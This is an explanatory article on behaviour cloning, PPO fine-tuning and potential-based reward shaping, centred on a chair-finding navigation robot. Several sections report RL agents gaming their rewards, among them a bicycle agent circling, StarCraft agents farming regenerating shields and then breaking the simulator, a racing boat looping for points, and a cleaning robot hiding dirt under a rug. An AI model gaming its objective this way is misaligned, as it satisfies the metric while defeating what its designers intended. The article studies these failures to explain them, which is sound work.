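# Behaviour cloning followed by PPO fine-tuning, compared with hand-designed reward shaping

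## What are behaviour cloning, PPO and reward shaping?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment, receives a number called the reward, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more of it. This works poorly when a task is long and the only reward comes at the end, because an untrained agent almost never gets that far. One remedy is reward shaping, in which the designer adds rewards for intermediate progress. Another is to start with behaviour cloning, which trains the agent to copy recordings of the task done well. PPO (proximal policy optimisation), a widely used reinforcement-learning algorithm, then improves the trained agent using a reward only for success.

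### A robot that has to find a chair

In object-goal navigation, a simulated robot starts somewhere in a house it has never seen, with an instruction such as "find a chair". *ObjectNav Revisited* (Batra, Gokaslan and colleagues, 2020) sets out a consensus definition of the task. In the version used in *PIRLNav* (Ramrakhya, Batra and colleagues, 2023), the robot has a colour camera and a sensor that gives its position and heading relative to where it started. Its six actions are to move forward 25 centimetres, turn left or right by 30 degrees, tilt the camera up or down by 30 degrees, and stop. An attempt, or episode, succeeds if the robot stops within a metre of a chair inside 500 steps, at a spot from which it could see the chair by turning. People find this easy. Wang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in RL-Based Methods for Object-Goal Navigation?*, measured 98% success for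 human experts on one set of scanned buildings, against 85.3% for their own best system.

The state is everything that affects what happens next, such as the positions of the robot, the walls and the chairs. The robot receives only an observation, the part of the state its sensors pick up. A policy is the rule that turns observations into behaviour. Here it is a neural network with adjustable weights θ that gives a probability π<sub>θ</sub>(a | o) to each action a after an observation o. Because one camera frame shows little of a house, the network of Ramrakhya and colleagues also carries a memory from step to step.

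Training aims at the return, the sum of future rewards with later ones counting for less:

$$R_t = \sum_{i=t}^{T} \gamma^{\,i-t}\, r_i$$

Here r<sub>i</sub> is the reward at step i, T is the last step, and the discount factor γ is a number slightly below one. Suppose the robot earns a reward of 1 for stopping beside the chair at step 200, and γ is 0.99. The return is 0.99<sup>10</sup>, or about 0.90, from step 190, but only about 0.14 from the first step. The designer's choice of γ therefore determines how much a distant success adds to the return.

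A reward of 1 for success and 0 for everything else is a sparse reward. It is easy to write and close to what the designer wants, but it gives an untrained policy almost nothing to learn from. *Object Goal Navigation using Goal-Oriented Semantic Exploration* (Chaplot, Gandhi and colleagues, 2020) reports a random-policy baseline on a similar robot. The policy found the object in 0.4% of 1,000 episodes in one set of buildings and 0.5% of 2,000 episodes in another. These rates are low partly because one of the robot's six actions, stop, ends the episode. A robot that picks evenly among the six stops after six steps on average, and its chance of still moving after 50 steps is about one in 9,000. Reinforcement learning makes actions more likely when they lead to a better return than usual, so it has little to reinforce when nearly every episode returns zero. When Ramrakhya and colleagues tried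 a sparse reward without demonstrations, training made no progress.

### Behaviour cloning

A demonstration is a recorded sequence of observations and actions. Behaviour cloning treats a pile of them as an ordinary supervised-learning problem, with the observation as the input and the demonstrator's action as the right answer. Ramrakhya and colleagues collected 77,000 demonstrations from people who steered the robot remotely, and chose the weights that minimise

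$$L(\theta) = \sum_{\text{demonstrations}} \; \sum_{t} -\log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid o_t)$$

where a<sub>t</sub> is the action the person took on seeing o<sub>t</sub>. The loss is the negative log-probability of the demonstrator's action. If the person turned left and the policy gave "turn left" a probability of 0.9, that step adds 0.11 to the loss. At a probability of 0.1 it adds 2.30. A person crossing a room presses "forward" many times for each turn, and the team gave extra weight to the steps where the action changes. For robots whose actions are continuous quantities, Kernbach, Elsheikh and colleagues (2026), in *Actor-Critic Pretraining for Proximal Policy Optimization*, minimised the squared distance between the expert's action and the policy's average action. That amounts to the same loss if the policy's actions follow a bell curve of fixed width.

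Cloning needs no reward and no exploration, but the policy learns only which action goes with which view, not what its actions lead to. Suppose the robot cuts a corner and ends up with its camera against a door frame. The people who made the recordings steered cleanly through doorways, so the data contain few views like this one, and the policy's next action is close to a guess. That guess may lead to a view even less like those in the data, where the policy makes more mistakes, a problem called compounding error.

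Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed how bad it can get. In the form restated by Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2011), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, the result is

$$J(\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + T^2 \varepsilon$$

J is the total expected cost of a policy over T steps, π* is the expert's policy, and ε is the probability that the cloned policy picks a different action from the expert. The theorem assumes that each step costs between 0 and 1, and it measures ε on the states the expert visits, not on those the clone reaches. T is squared because the clone has a chance of about ε at each of T steps of leaving the states the expert visits, and in the worst case it then incurs the maximum cost on every remaining step, of which there may be nearly T.

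With one wrong action in a thousand, the bound allows an extra cost of up to 10 over 100 steps and up to 250 over 500 steps, where the largest possible cost is 500. If the error rate is above 0.2%, the bound for a 500-step task exceeds 500 and so guarantees nothing.

This is a worst case, though some problems reach it. Ross and colleagues also proved a smaller bound, proportional to T, for tasks where the expert could recover from a mistake within a few steps. This bound requires a low error rate on the states the learner itself visits. Their algorithm, DAgger, achieves this by having the expert label those states. Reinforcement learning after cloning also trains on states the learner visits, but it uses the reward instead of expert labels.

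Later theoretical results differ for discrete and continuous actions. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) reviews earlier work and reports that compounding error appears milder when actions are discrete, as the chair-finding robot's are, and that changing the loss can remove the error's dependence on task length. For continuous actions, Simchowitz and colleagues proved in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) that the error can grow exponentially with task length for broad classes of cloning algorithms, and that longer demonstrations do not help.

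### PPO

Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, introduced PPO at OpenAI. Wang and colleagues describe it as the dominant choice both in object-finding and in robotics more widely, including walking robots and agile drones. It trains two networks side by side. The actor is the policy. The critic estimates the return to expect from a given state if the actor carries on as it is. The difference between what happened and what the critic expected is the advantage:

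$$\hat{A}_t = R_t - V(s_t)$$

where V(s<sub>t</sub>) is the critic's estimate. Say the robot stands in a hallway and the critic puts the expected return at 0.30. If the robot turns left, finds a chair and ends with a return of 0.90, the advantage of turning left is +0.60. If it wanders until time runs out, the advantage is −0.30. A single episode is a noisy guide to whether left was a good idea, so Schulman and colleagues use an estimate that can also draw on the critic's opinion of the states that follow. Walking into a room where the critic's estimate jumps from 0.30 to 0.50 then counts in favour of the step that led there, even though no reward has arrived yet. A good critic therefore supplies some of the intermediate feedback that a sparse reward lacks, but it has to see successes before it can predict them.

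Training runs in a loop. The current policy acts for a while, the algorithm computes an advantage for every action taken, and several rounds of gradient ascent on that batch adjust the policy. Then the batch goes in the bin and the new policy collects a fresh one. Going over the same batch several times saves experience, but without some restraint it often produces updates large enough to wreck the policy. PPO's restraint works on the probability ratio, which is the new policy's probability for an action divided by the probability under the policy that collected the batch:

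$$\rho_t = \pi_{\text{new}}(a_t \mid s_t) \,/\, \pi_{\text{old}}(a_t \mid s_t)$$

The ratio starts at 1. It can become enormous for an action the old policy hardly ever took: a rise from 0.1% to 5% is a ratio of 50. The textbook *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) links such extremes to sudden shifts in the policy and to catastrophic forgetting, the abrupt loss of skills already learnt. PPO therefore maximises a clipped objective,

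$$L^{\text{CLIP}} = \mathbb{E}_t\left[\min\left(\rho_t \hat{A}_t,\; \rho_t^{\text{clip}} \hat{A}_t\right)\right]$$

in which E<sub>t</sub> is the average over the batch and ρ<sub>t</sub><sup>clip</sup> is the clipped ratio: it equals ρ<sub>t</sub> inside the range from 1−ε to 1+ε, and the nearer end of that range outside it. This ε is a setting, usually 0.2, and has nothing to do with the error rate in the cloning theorem.

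Suppose that partway through an update the probability of "turn left" in the hallway has risen from 0.20 to 0.26, a ratio of 1.3. With the advantage of +0.60, the unclipped term is 1.3 × 0.60 = 0.78 and the clipped term is 1.2 × 0.60 = 0.72. The minimum is 0.72, and it stays there however much further the probability rises. The gradient from this sample is therefore zero, so the sample no longer pushes the probability up.

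If the same action has an advantage of −0.30 instead, the unclipped term is −0.39 and the clipped term is −0.36. The minimum is the unclipped term, so the gradient is nonzero and pushes the probability back down. A bad action can become more likely because the same network handles every situation, so an update for one sample can affect others. The same logic applies when the probability falls, as shown in the two rows for a ratio of 0.7.

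| Ratio | Advantage | Unclipped term | Clipped term | Minimum | Effect of this sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | +0.60 | 0.78 | 0.72 | 0.72 | none |
| 1.3 | −0.30 | −0.39 | −0.36 | −0.39 | lowers the probability |
| 0.7 | +0.60 | 0.42 | 0.48 | 0.42 | raises the probability |
| 0.7 | −0.30 | −0.21 | −0.24 | −0.24 | none |

Once the policy has moved far enough in the direction that a sample's advantage favours, the clip stops that sample from pushing it further. If the policy has moved the wrong way, the sample can always push it back. The formula also shows why sparse rewards are a problem. If every return is zero and the critic has learnt to predict zero, every advantage is zero, so the objective is flat whatever the policy does.

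Schulman and colleagues tested the clip on seven simulated robotics tasks, with scores scaled so that a random policy gets 0 and the best result gets 1. With a clip of 0.2, the average score was 0.82. With no clip or other restraint, it was −0.39, worse than random, mainly because the score collapsed on one task. Wang and colleagues found that a much tighter clip, 0.001, severely limited learning.

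PPO's clipping only loosely limits the probability ratio. It removes the gain from pushing a sample's ratio beyond the range, but updates driven by the rest of the batch can still push it there, as a theorem in *Truly Proximal Policy Optimization* (2019) shows. *You May Not Need Ratio Clipping in PPO* (2022) reports ratios from about 0.007 to 4.5 on a simulated four-legged robot, where the nominal range was 0.9 to 1.1. The ratios spread further as the number of passes over each batch increased.

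Even if PPO's clip held perfectly, it would limit only how far the policy moves in each round, because the ratio compares the new policy with the one from the previous round. An action whose probability starts at 1% and grows by a fifth each round reaches 38% after twenty rounds. PPO itself doesn't keep a cloned policy close to its demonstrations, so some recipes add a KL penalty that grows as the policy moves away from the clone.

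### Two places to put the designer's knowledge

Reward shaping adds hand-written rewards for progress to the reward for finishing the task, so the agent gets feedback long before its first success. For example, Chaplot and colleagues rewarded their robot each time it got closer to the nearest target object.

In *Specification gaming*, Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) define the term as behaviour that satisfies the letter of an objective without achieving the result its designer intended. For example, a robot that is rewarded for each metre it moves closer to the chair, but not penalised for moving away, could earn more reward by pacing back and forth for the whole episode.

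Reward shaping and behaviour cloning both give the agent some of the designer's knowledge of how to do the task, and in one setting they are nearly the same. *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999) described a class of shaping rewards that are derived from a score for each state and leave the best policy unchanged. *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (Wiewiora, 2003) then proved that for Q-learning, an algorithm that keeps a running estimate of the value of each action, these rewards have exactly the same effect as adding the scores to the starting estimates. This kind of shaping therefore gives the agent a starting point, as cloning does, but a weaker one. The score is the same for every action in a given state, so the agent's first choice is as random as before, whereas a cloned policy imitates the demonstrated behaviour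 from the first step.

No such equivalence holds for PPO with neural networks, where the two choices can interact. Sohm, Ramachandran and D'Andrea (2026) found this in *KlaskTron-IL* when they combined cloned starting policies with rewards of different density on a robotic two-player game. A designer who knows how to do a task can put that knowledge into the reward, which the agent maximises throughout training, or into the starting policy, which training can overwrite.

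## How do shaped rewards work, and how do they go wrong?

A shaped reward gives the agent rewards for progress as well as for success. This can go wrong if the agent keeps the reward for progress it later gives up. A corridor with a goal at one end shows the problem and a way to fix it.

### Pacing in a corridor

A robot stands in a corridor, ten steps from the goal. It can step forward or back, and the episode ends when it reaches the goal. With a discount factor γ of 0.99 and a sparse reward of 1 at the goal, walking straight there earns 0.99<sup>9</sup>, or about 0.91, while pacing back and forth earns nothing.

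Now the designer adds 0.1 for every step towards the goal. The direct walk earns

$$0.1\,(1 + 0.99 + \dots + 0.99^{9}) + 0.99^{9} \approx 0.96 + 0.91 = 1.87$$

A robot that steps forward, back, forward and back for ever collects 0.1 on every other step:

$$0.1\,(1 + 0.99^2 + 0.99^4 + \dots) = \frac{0.1}{1 - 0.99^2} \approx 5.03$$

The best policy under this reward never finishes the task. With a time limit, the best policy still paces for as long as it can before walking to the goal, because one lap of pacing raises the return from 1.87 to 1.93 and each further lap adds a little more. An algorithm that learns this behaviour has worked correctly, since it found the policy with the highest return.

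### Potential-based shaping

The bonus fails because it pays for forward steps and charges nothing for backward ones. Ng and colleagues proposed a form that balances the two. The designer gives every state s a score Φ(s), called its potential, and adds the following amount to the ordinary reward whenever the agent moves from s to s′:

$$F(s, s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

To see why this leaves the best policy unchanged, take any episode that passes through the states s<sub>0</sub>, s<sub>1</sub> and so on up to s<sub>N</sub>, and add up the discounted shaping rewards:

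$$\sum_{t=0}^{N-1} \gamma^t \left[\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\right] = \gamma^N \Phi(s_N) - \Phi(s_0)$$

Every potential in the middle of the episode appears twice in the sum, with a plus sign when the agent arrives at the state and a minus sign when it leaves. Both carry the same discount, so they cancel, leaving only the terms for the first and last states. If the last state's term is zero, the shaped return of every episode is the ordinary return minus Φ(s<sub>0</sub>). The agent cannot affect Φ(s<sub>0</sub>), the potential of its starting state, so shaping changes every policy's return by the same amount and their ranking stays the same. This holds for any starting state. A policy that is slightly worse than the best is also worse by the same margin with or without shaping.

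The proof holds only if that last term vanishes. In a task that never ends, it does so as long as γ is below one and the potentials are bounded, because γ<sup>N</sup> shrinks towards zero. In a task that ends, the designer has to set the potential of the final state to zero. *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) gives an example of what can happen otherwise. From one state, the agent can end the episode with a reward of either 100 or zero. The designer has mistakenly given the zero-reward ending a potential of 1,000 and the other a potential of 10. With γ at 0.99, the shaped reward is 990 for the zero-reward ending and about 110 for the other, so the best policy changes. Setting both final potentials to zero prevents this.

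The rule covers episodes that a time limit cuts short, which is easy to overlook. If a state is the last one in an episode, its potential must be zero there, but it can keep its usual potential in episodes that pass through it. The proof also assumes that the shaping formula and the agent's return use the same γ. If γ equals one, every episode must eventually end.

For the corridor, let the potential be 0.1 times the number of steps the robot has advanced, and zero at the goal. The first step forward gives a shaping reward of 0.99 × 0.1, or 0.099. Stepping back gives −0.1, which is −0.099 after one step of discounting, so pacing back and forth adds no reward overall. On the direct walk, the first nine steps give between 0.099 and 0.091 each and the final step gives −0.9, so the discounted total is zero.

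| Behaviour | Sparse reward | 0.1 per forward step | Potential-based |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walk straight to the goal | 0.91 | 1.87 | 0.91 |
| Pace back and forth for ever | 0 | 5.03 | 0 |

Ng and colleagues also proved a converse: any added reward that lacks this form can make a bad policy the best one in some task, unless the designer knows more about how the task behaves. Other bonuses may still be safe in a particular environment, but the designer has to check them there.

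The guarantee doesn't cover how quickly an agent finds the best policy. Müller and Kudenko (2025), in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, point out that when potentials are positive, a small enough improvement earns a negative shaping reward, because the discount on the new potential outweighs the gain. With γ at 0.99, the potential has to rise by about 1% for the reward to be positive. If the corridor were 200 steps long, the robot would receive a small penalty for each forward step beyond the hundredth. Walking to the goal would still be the best policy, but the shaping reward would no longer help an agent find it.

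### Shaping and starting values

The corridor example shows why Wiewiora could equate this kind of shaping with a choice of starting values in Q-learning. The agent keeps a table with an estimate for each action in each state. After every step, it moves the estimate for the action it took towards a target, which is the reward it received plus γ times the highest estimate in the state it reached.

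Suppose agent A receives shaping rewards and starts with a table of zeros, while agent B receives no shaping rewards and starts with each table entry equal to its state's potential. Both are three steps along the corridor, where the potential is 0.3, and step forward to a potential of 0.4. Agent A receives 0.99 × 0.4 − 0.3 = 0.096, which is also the gap between its target and its entry because its table holds only zeros. Agent B receives no reward, but its target is 0.99 × 0.4 = 0.396 and its entry is 0.3, so its gap is also 0.096. If they had stepped back instead, both gaps would have been −0.102. After trying each direction once from that cell, each agent learns to prefer going forward.

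Wiewiora's proof extends this by induction to the whole of training. Given the same experience, B's entries always exceed A's by exactly Φ(s). This difference is the same for all actions in a state, so any rule that chooses actions by comparing entries gives both agents the same choices. The usual rules all compare entries, including those that mix in random actions.

Wiewiora recommends setting the starting values instead of changing the reward, at least when there are few enough states to store in a table. With either method, the designer supplies a first guess about which states are promising, and experience gradually replaces it.

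Shaping can also fail when the agent's initial value estimates are too high or too low. Müller and Kudenko gave a Q-learning agent the ideal potential, the true value of each state under the best policy, on a 25-by-25 grid with a reward only at the far corner. With this potential, the shaped reward is zero for the best action and negative for any other. When all the Q-values started at 1, or all at −1, the agent failed to learn a good route within 100,000 steps. It succeeded when they started within 0.01 of zero. An agent with high starting values has to try every action before it can recognise the good one, while an agent with low starting values keeps choosing whichever mediocre action it tries first.

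The equivalence doesn't hold for PPO because its actor learns from advantages rather than a table of values. Ng and colleagues observed that under any policy, potential-based shaping lowers the value of a state and the value of each action in it by the same Φ(s). An advantage is the difference between those two values, so shaping leaves the true advantages unchanged and would have no effect if PPO had a perfect critic.

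Potential-based shaping can therefore help PPO only while the critic is wrong. Early in training the critic predicts roughly zero everywhere, so a forward step with a shaping reward of 0.096 looks better than expected and the actor learns to repeat it. Later, the critic learns that the remaining shaping rewards from any state s add up to −Φ(s). The same step then has an estimated advantage of 0.096 − 0.396 + 0.3, which is zero. If the robot hasn't found the goal by then, shaping gives it no more guidance than a sparse reward would. The early help also depends on how PPO estimates advantages. An estimate that uses only complete returns doesn't favour forward steps over backward ones even at the start, because the total shaping reward from a state is the same whatever the robot does next.

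The nearest PPO counterpart to Wiewiora's result would be to initialise the critic to Φ. The equivalence would be loose, because a critic network shares its weights across states, so one update changes its output nearly everywhere. Müller and Kudenko describe setting initial values in deep reinforcement learning as difficult for a similar reason. This approach would also initialise only the critic, whereas behaviour cloning initialises the actor.

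### Why most shaped rewards take another form

Most shaped rewards in use are not potential-based. One reason is that the help from potential-based shaping fades once the critic learns to account for it, which may be too soon, while a plain bonus for progress keeps encouraging progress after that point.

Designers also tend to think in terms of events rather than scores for whole situations. *Action Guidance* (Huang and Ontañón, 2020) uses a typical training reward for a simple real-time strategy game: 1 for harvesting a resource, 1 for bringing it home, 1 for producing a worker, 7 for each combat unit, 1 for each valid attack and 5 for winning the match. Such a list is quick to write and easy to adjust. Turning it into a potential would require a state that records everything achieved so far and a final step that cancels all the rewards.

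Some reward terms are meant to change the final behaviour, which potential-based shaping by design cannot do. For example, a robotics engineer who wants smooth, economical movement penalises jerky motion because the original reward does not distinguish a smooth walk from a jerky one.

Another common form gives the agent Φ itself, its level of progress, as a reward at every step. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards*, a study of robot locomotion, calls this direct reward shaping, whereas the potential-based version rewards improvement in Φ. Direct shaping suits a task such as matching a target speed, where the whole aim is to hold a good state, but it works much less well for a task with an end. In the corridor, a robot that stood one step short of the goal forever would receive 0.9 per step, for a return of 90 from that point, compared with 1 for finishing.

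### Payments the agent can collect again

*Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping* (Randløv and Alstrøm, 1998) describes a real case similar to the pacing robot. An agent had to balance a simulated bicycle and ride it to a goal. Early experiments rewarded the agent for riding towards the goal but did not punish it for riding away. It rode in circles of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point, collecting reward whenever it headed towards the goal and losing none when it headed away.

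An agent can also collect the same reward repeatedly without travelling if the reward depends on a resource that refills. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collects first-hand accounts of unexpected behaviour in AI systems, including one from Mikayel Samvelyan, who led the work on the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge. In this benchmark, a team of agents, each controlling one unit, fights an enemy army in the game StarCraft II. Samvelyan and colleagues rewarded the agents for damage to the enemy's health or shields. Units of the Protoss, one of the game's races, regenerate their shields over time. The agents learnt to hold off from killing these units, let the shields recover and then shoot them down again. If the reward had been based on the change in the enemy's total health and shields, the agents would have lost reward for every point that grew back, and the cycle would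 have produced no net reward.

In another account from the same collection, the programmer Peter Whidden rewarded an agent playing the video game *Pokémon Red* for reaching screens unlike any it had seen before. The bonus got the agent out of the starting room quickly. Outside, it stopped at a spot where animated water, flowers and wandering characters kept producing new screens. Whidden meant to reward each new place once, but the bonus measured novelty by comparing pixels.

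Sometimes the shaped rewards are already built into the game. Researchers at OpenAI trained an agent to play the boat-racing game *CoastRunners*, using the game's score as the reward. The agent circled a lagoon, hitting three targets each time they reappeared, and never finished the race. Its score was on average 20% higher than human players achieved.

In all these cases the agent can leave a situation, return to it, and gain net reward. A designer can look for such cycles before training, but has to know the environment well to find them. The damage reward looks harmless unless the designer considers that shields regenerate, and Dharna and colleagues note that a different layout of targets might have kept the boat on course under the same scoring rules.

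### Payments that discourage risk and exploration

An agent can also go wrong by stopping. In *Overcoming Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Demonstrations*, Nair, McGrew and colleagues (2017) trained a simulated robot arm to stack blocks into a tower. For towers of four or more blocks, they used a "step reward", which at every moment equalled the number of blocks in place, excluding the bottom one. They also had 100 demonstrations that people recorded using virtual-reality controllers.

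In one version of the training, the arm could replay the demonstrations as though they were its own experience, but it was not trained to copy the demonstrators' actions. It learnt to add one block and then pause, and it never completed a four-block tower. With one block added, it received a reward of 1 at every step, even if it did nothing. Suppose that reaching for the next block could only end in success, for 2 per step, or in knocking the first one off, for 0. The attempt would be worth making only if it succeeded more than half the time, and an arm that has barely learnt to grasp succeeds far less often. Nair and colleagues describe the pause as a local optimum in a shaped reward, where small changes to the behaviour made the return worse, although a large change would have made it much better.

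Adding a behaviour-cloning loss to the training fixed this. The loss pulled the arm's actions towards the demonstrators' wherever the critic rated those higher, and success on four blocks rose from 0% to 91%. Copying the demonstrators got the arm past the point where its own estimates favoured stopping. Starting some practice episodes partway through a demonstration, with the tower partly built, raised success on six blocks from 4% to 32%. These figures rest on two training runs per method for four blocks and one for six, though the rise from 0% to 91% is still hard to attribute to luck. The algorithm was DDPG, which reuses old experience in a way PPO does not.

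The chair-finding robot has a milder version of the problem. The usual shaped reward for this task goes up for every metre by which the shortest path to the nearest target shrinks, and down for every metre by which it grows. That is close to the potential-based form, so pacing back and forth earns almost nothing. But Maksymets and colleagues pointed out in 2021 that the reward penalises exploration, because it is calculated from the chairs' actual locations, which the robot has to discover by searching. When the robot looks into a bedroom that turns out to have no chair, it loses reward for every metre of the detour, even though looking was sensible given the evidence it had.

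The robot recovers the lost reward only if it comes back out before time runs out. Ignoring discounting, the distance rewards over an episode add up to the starting distance minus the final distance. A robot that starts 8 metres from a chair, searches the wrong end of the house and runs out of time 14 metres away loses 6, while one that never leaves the hallway loses nothing. Both have failed, and a sparse reward would be the same for both. Grześ's rule prevents this error by setting the potential to zero at the end of the episode, which would cancel the difference. Even then, the robot would receive the penalty for a detour immediately and the benefit of what it found out much later, which makes good searching harder to learn.

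### When the underlying reward is wrong

Potential-based shaping preserves the optimal policies of whatever reward it is added to, even a bad one. *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld* (Osei, 2026) gives a small, controlled example of a bad reward. A cleaning robot moves around a grid of 25 cells, four of which are dirty. It can vacuum up dirt and carry it to a bin, or cover the dirt with a rug. The reward comes from a simple sensor that counts the cells that don't look dirty, so covering dirt raises the reward as much as vacuuming it. The true objective, which the agent never observes, is the number of loads it delivers to the bin.

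Osei first ran two hand-written policies on 20 random layouts. One covered all the mess and delivered nothing, yet ended with a sensor score of 24.0, the maximum. The other cleaned instead, delivering 3.6 loads on average, and scored 23.9. The sensor reward was therefore almost the same for covering mess as for cleaning it.

Osei then trained an agent on the sensor reward with potential-based shaping, which was meant only to speed up learning. The potential rose as the robot approached the nearest dirt, or the bin if it was carrying dirt. The trained policy covered two patches of dirt, delivered none, and ended with a sensor score of 23. This result is consistent with the theorem, because potential-based shaping cannot make delivering dirt better than covering it if both earn the same original reward. Here the shaping led the robot to the dirt, where using the rug was easier than delivering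 the dirt to the bin.

A second agent was penalised for covering dirt and for ending the episode with an undelivered load, and its training data included demonstrations of honest cleaning. It covered nothing and delivered two of the four loads. Osei's accounting implies that it ended the episode still holding a third. The experiment trained only one agent of each kind, on one fixed layout. The first agent clearly failed, but the experiment can't show how much the demonstrations contributed to the second agent's behaviour, because the penalties changed at the same time.

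### Repairs and their limits

The most direct repair is to find the exploit and remove it. Whidden raised the threshold for what counted as a new screen, and the agent left the flowers and explored the rest of the map. This works when somebody notices the problem and the cause is simple. But in the StarCraft benchmark, after the designers fixed the shield reward, the agents broke the simulator itself.

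A more general approach is to fade the shaping out. The designer multiplies the extra terms by a weight that falls from one to zero over training, so that the agent finishes on the sparse reward alone. In the corridor, walking to the goal becomes the best policy once the bonus drops below about 0.02 per step, a fifth of its original size. But a robot that has spent most of its training pacing may by then pace so consistently that it almost never reaches the goal, so it cannot discover that walking there now earns more. If the designer fades the bonus too early, the robot is left with only the sparse reward before it can reach the goal. The critic also has to keep relearning its predictions as the reward changes. A fading potential avoids the pacing problem, because the guarantee still holds when potentials change over time, as Müller and Kudenko note in reviewing earlier work. However, Wiewiora's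 equivalence with starting values no longer holds in that case.

Huang and Ontañón tried a fix that keeps the shaped and sparse rewards separate. They trained two policies in µRTS, a simplified real-time strategy game. A helper policy learnt from the shaped reward, and the main policy learnt only from the sparse one. At first the helper chose the action 95% of the time, so the main policy could learn from successes it would never have reached alone. After a set period, the helper's share fell steadily to zero. Both policies learnt from the same games through PPO's clipped objective, where the probability ratio compared each policy with whichever one had chosen the action. Huang and Ontañón call the method action guidance and describe it as a kind of imitation learning in which the demonstrator is still learning.

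They compared it with plain PPO on three tasks: attacking the enemy, building combat units and beating a weak opponent. The short schedule began withdrawing the helper after 800,000 steps and finished a million steps later. The long one began after two million steps and finished seven million later. Some runs also skipped updates on batches that contained no reward, because too many empty batches seemed to make the main policy settle prematurely. The scores below are sparse rewards averaged over ten training runs. In the last column, 1 means a win in every match and −1 means a loss in every match.

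| Training | Attacking | Combat units | Match result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse reward | 3.30 | 0.00 | −0.07 |
| Shaped reward | 10.00 | 9.57 | 0.08 |
| Guidance, short | 11.00 | 2.95 | −0.06 |
| Guidance, short, skipping empty batches | 11.00 | 9.48 | −0.05 |
| Guidance, long | 11.00 | 8.31 | 0.11 |
| Guidance, long, skipping empty batches | 11.00 | 6.96 | 0.52 |

The shaped reward got agents to build combat units when the sparse reward produced none. In the matches, though, it produced a score barely above a draw. This may be because it gave 7 for a single combat unit and only 5 for victory. A typical agent trained on it built up an impressive economy but still hadn't won after 6,000 units of game time, while a typical agent trained with long guidance sent its workers to attack at once and was about to win at 440.

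The results depend heavily on the schedule. With the short one, the helper's guidance ended before the main policy could win matches, and the main policy did no better than an agent trained on the sparse reward from the start. With the long one, it had time to learn the helper's behaviour. In the combat-unit task, agents trained on the shaped reward harvested every resource on the map before building anything, probably because harvesting was an easier way to earn reward. Agents with long guidance that skipped empty batches did the same, although they had never been rewarded for harvesting. Agents with short guidance that skipped empty batches learnt to harvest and build at the same time, which would leave them better prepared for an early attack. Skipping empty batches made the short schedule work on this task but lowered the average for the long one, and Huang and Ontañón call the evidence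 on it inconclusive. Results also varied widely between runs, and the best match result, 0.52, has a standard deviation of 0.35.

With action guidance, the designer still has to write a shaped reward, and its biases can still reach the final policy through the behaviour it teaches. Huang and Ontañón suggest action guidance as an alternative to how DeepMind trained AlphaStar, its StarCraft II program, which began by imitating recorded human games. Recorded games can also pass on bad habits, but nobody has to design a reward to produce the recordings.

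## How is a cloned policy fine-tuned with PPO?

Simply loading a cloned policy's weights into PPO's actor and training with a reward for success often makes the policy worse at first, and can ruin it altogether. One reason is that PPO needs a critic, which cloning doesn't produce. Another is that a weak policy spends most of its time at the start of a task, so early training concentrates there and can erase skills the policy needs later in the task.

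### The procedure

These steps follow the recipe that Ramrakhya and colleagues used for the chair-finding robot, with their settings.

1. **Clone the demonstrations.** Train the policy to predict the recorded actions, and keep the version that performs best.
2. **Attach a critic.** Copy the cloned weights into the actor. Add an output layer that predicts the return from the same internal features, with its weights set close to zero.
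3. **Train the critic alone.** Freeze everything else and let the cloned policy act. Sample its actions from its probabilities instead of always taking the likeliest one, because PPO will sample too. Continue until the critic's loss stops falling, which took about 8 million steps.
4. **Release the policy gradually.** Between 8 and 12 million steps, raise the actor's learning rate, which controls the size of its updates, from zero to 1.5 × 10<sup>−5</sup>. Over the same period, lower the critic's from 2.5 × 10<sup>−4</sup> to 1.5 × 10<sup>−5</sup>. Layers that the actor and critic share use the lower of the two rates. The layers that process camera images stay frozen throughout.
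5. **Train to convergence.** Run ordinary PPO on the sparse reward with both rates fixed. The team used a clip of 0.2, a discount factor of 0.99 and two passes over each batch, for 300 million steps.

A batch held up to 8,192 steps of experience, from 128 copies of the simulator running for 64 steps each.

### Why an untrained critic does damage

Most implementations of PPO estimate an action's advantage by adding up the critic's prediction errors over the following steps:

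$$\hat{A}_t = \sum_{l \ge 0} (\gamma\lambda)^l\, \delta_{t+l}, \qquad \delta_t = r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)$$

Each δ is the reward at one step plus the change in the critic's estimate. The setting λ, between 0 and 1, controls how quickly the weight on later steps shrinks. Ramrakhya and colleagues set γ to 0.99 and λ to 0.95, so a reward 100 steps ahead has a weight of (0.99 × 0.95)<sup>100</sup>, or about 0.002. With a sparse reward, the advantages through most of an episode therefore come almost entirely from the critic's estimates, and are arbitrary if those estimates are arbitrary.

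Suppose the robot is in a hallway with a room on either side. The clone's expected return is 0.50 from the left-hand room and 0.10 from the right-hand room. It turns left 80% of the time, so its expected return from the hallway is 0.8 × 0.50 + 0.2 × 0.10 = 0.42. The table compares an accurate critic with an untrained one whose outputs are arbitrary. For simplicity, it uses only the first δ and ignores discounting.

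| | Accurate critic | Untrained critic |
|---|---|---|
| Value of the hallway | 0.42 | 0.10 |
| Value of the left-hand room | 0.50 | −0.20 |
| Value of the right-hand room | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| Advantage of turning left | +0.08 | −0.30 |
| Advantage of turning right | −0.32 | +0.20 |

With the untrained critic, PPO makes turning left, the better action, less likely. If each round cut its probability by a fifth, roughly what a clip of 0.2 allows, it would fall from 80% to 41% in three rounds. The critic improves over these rounds, but the policy whose values it is learning has become worse.

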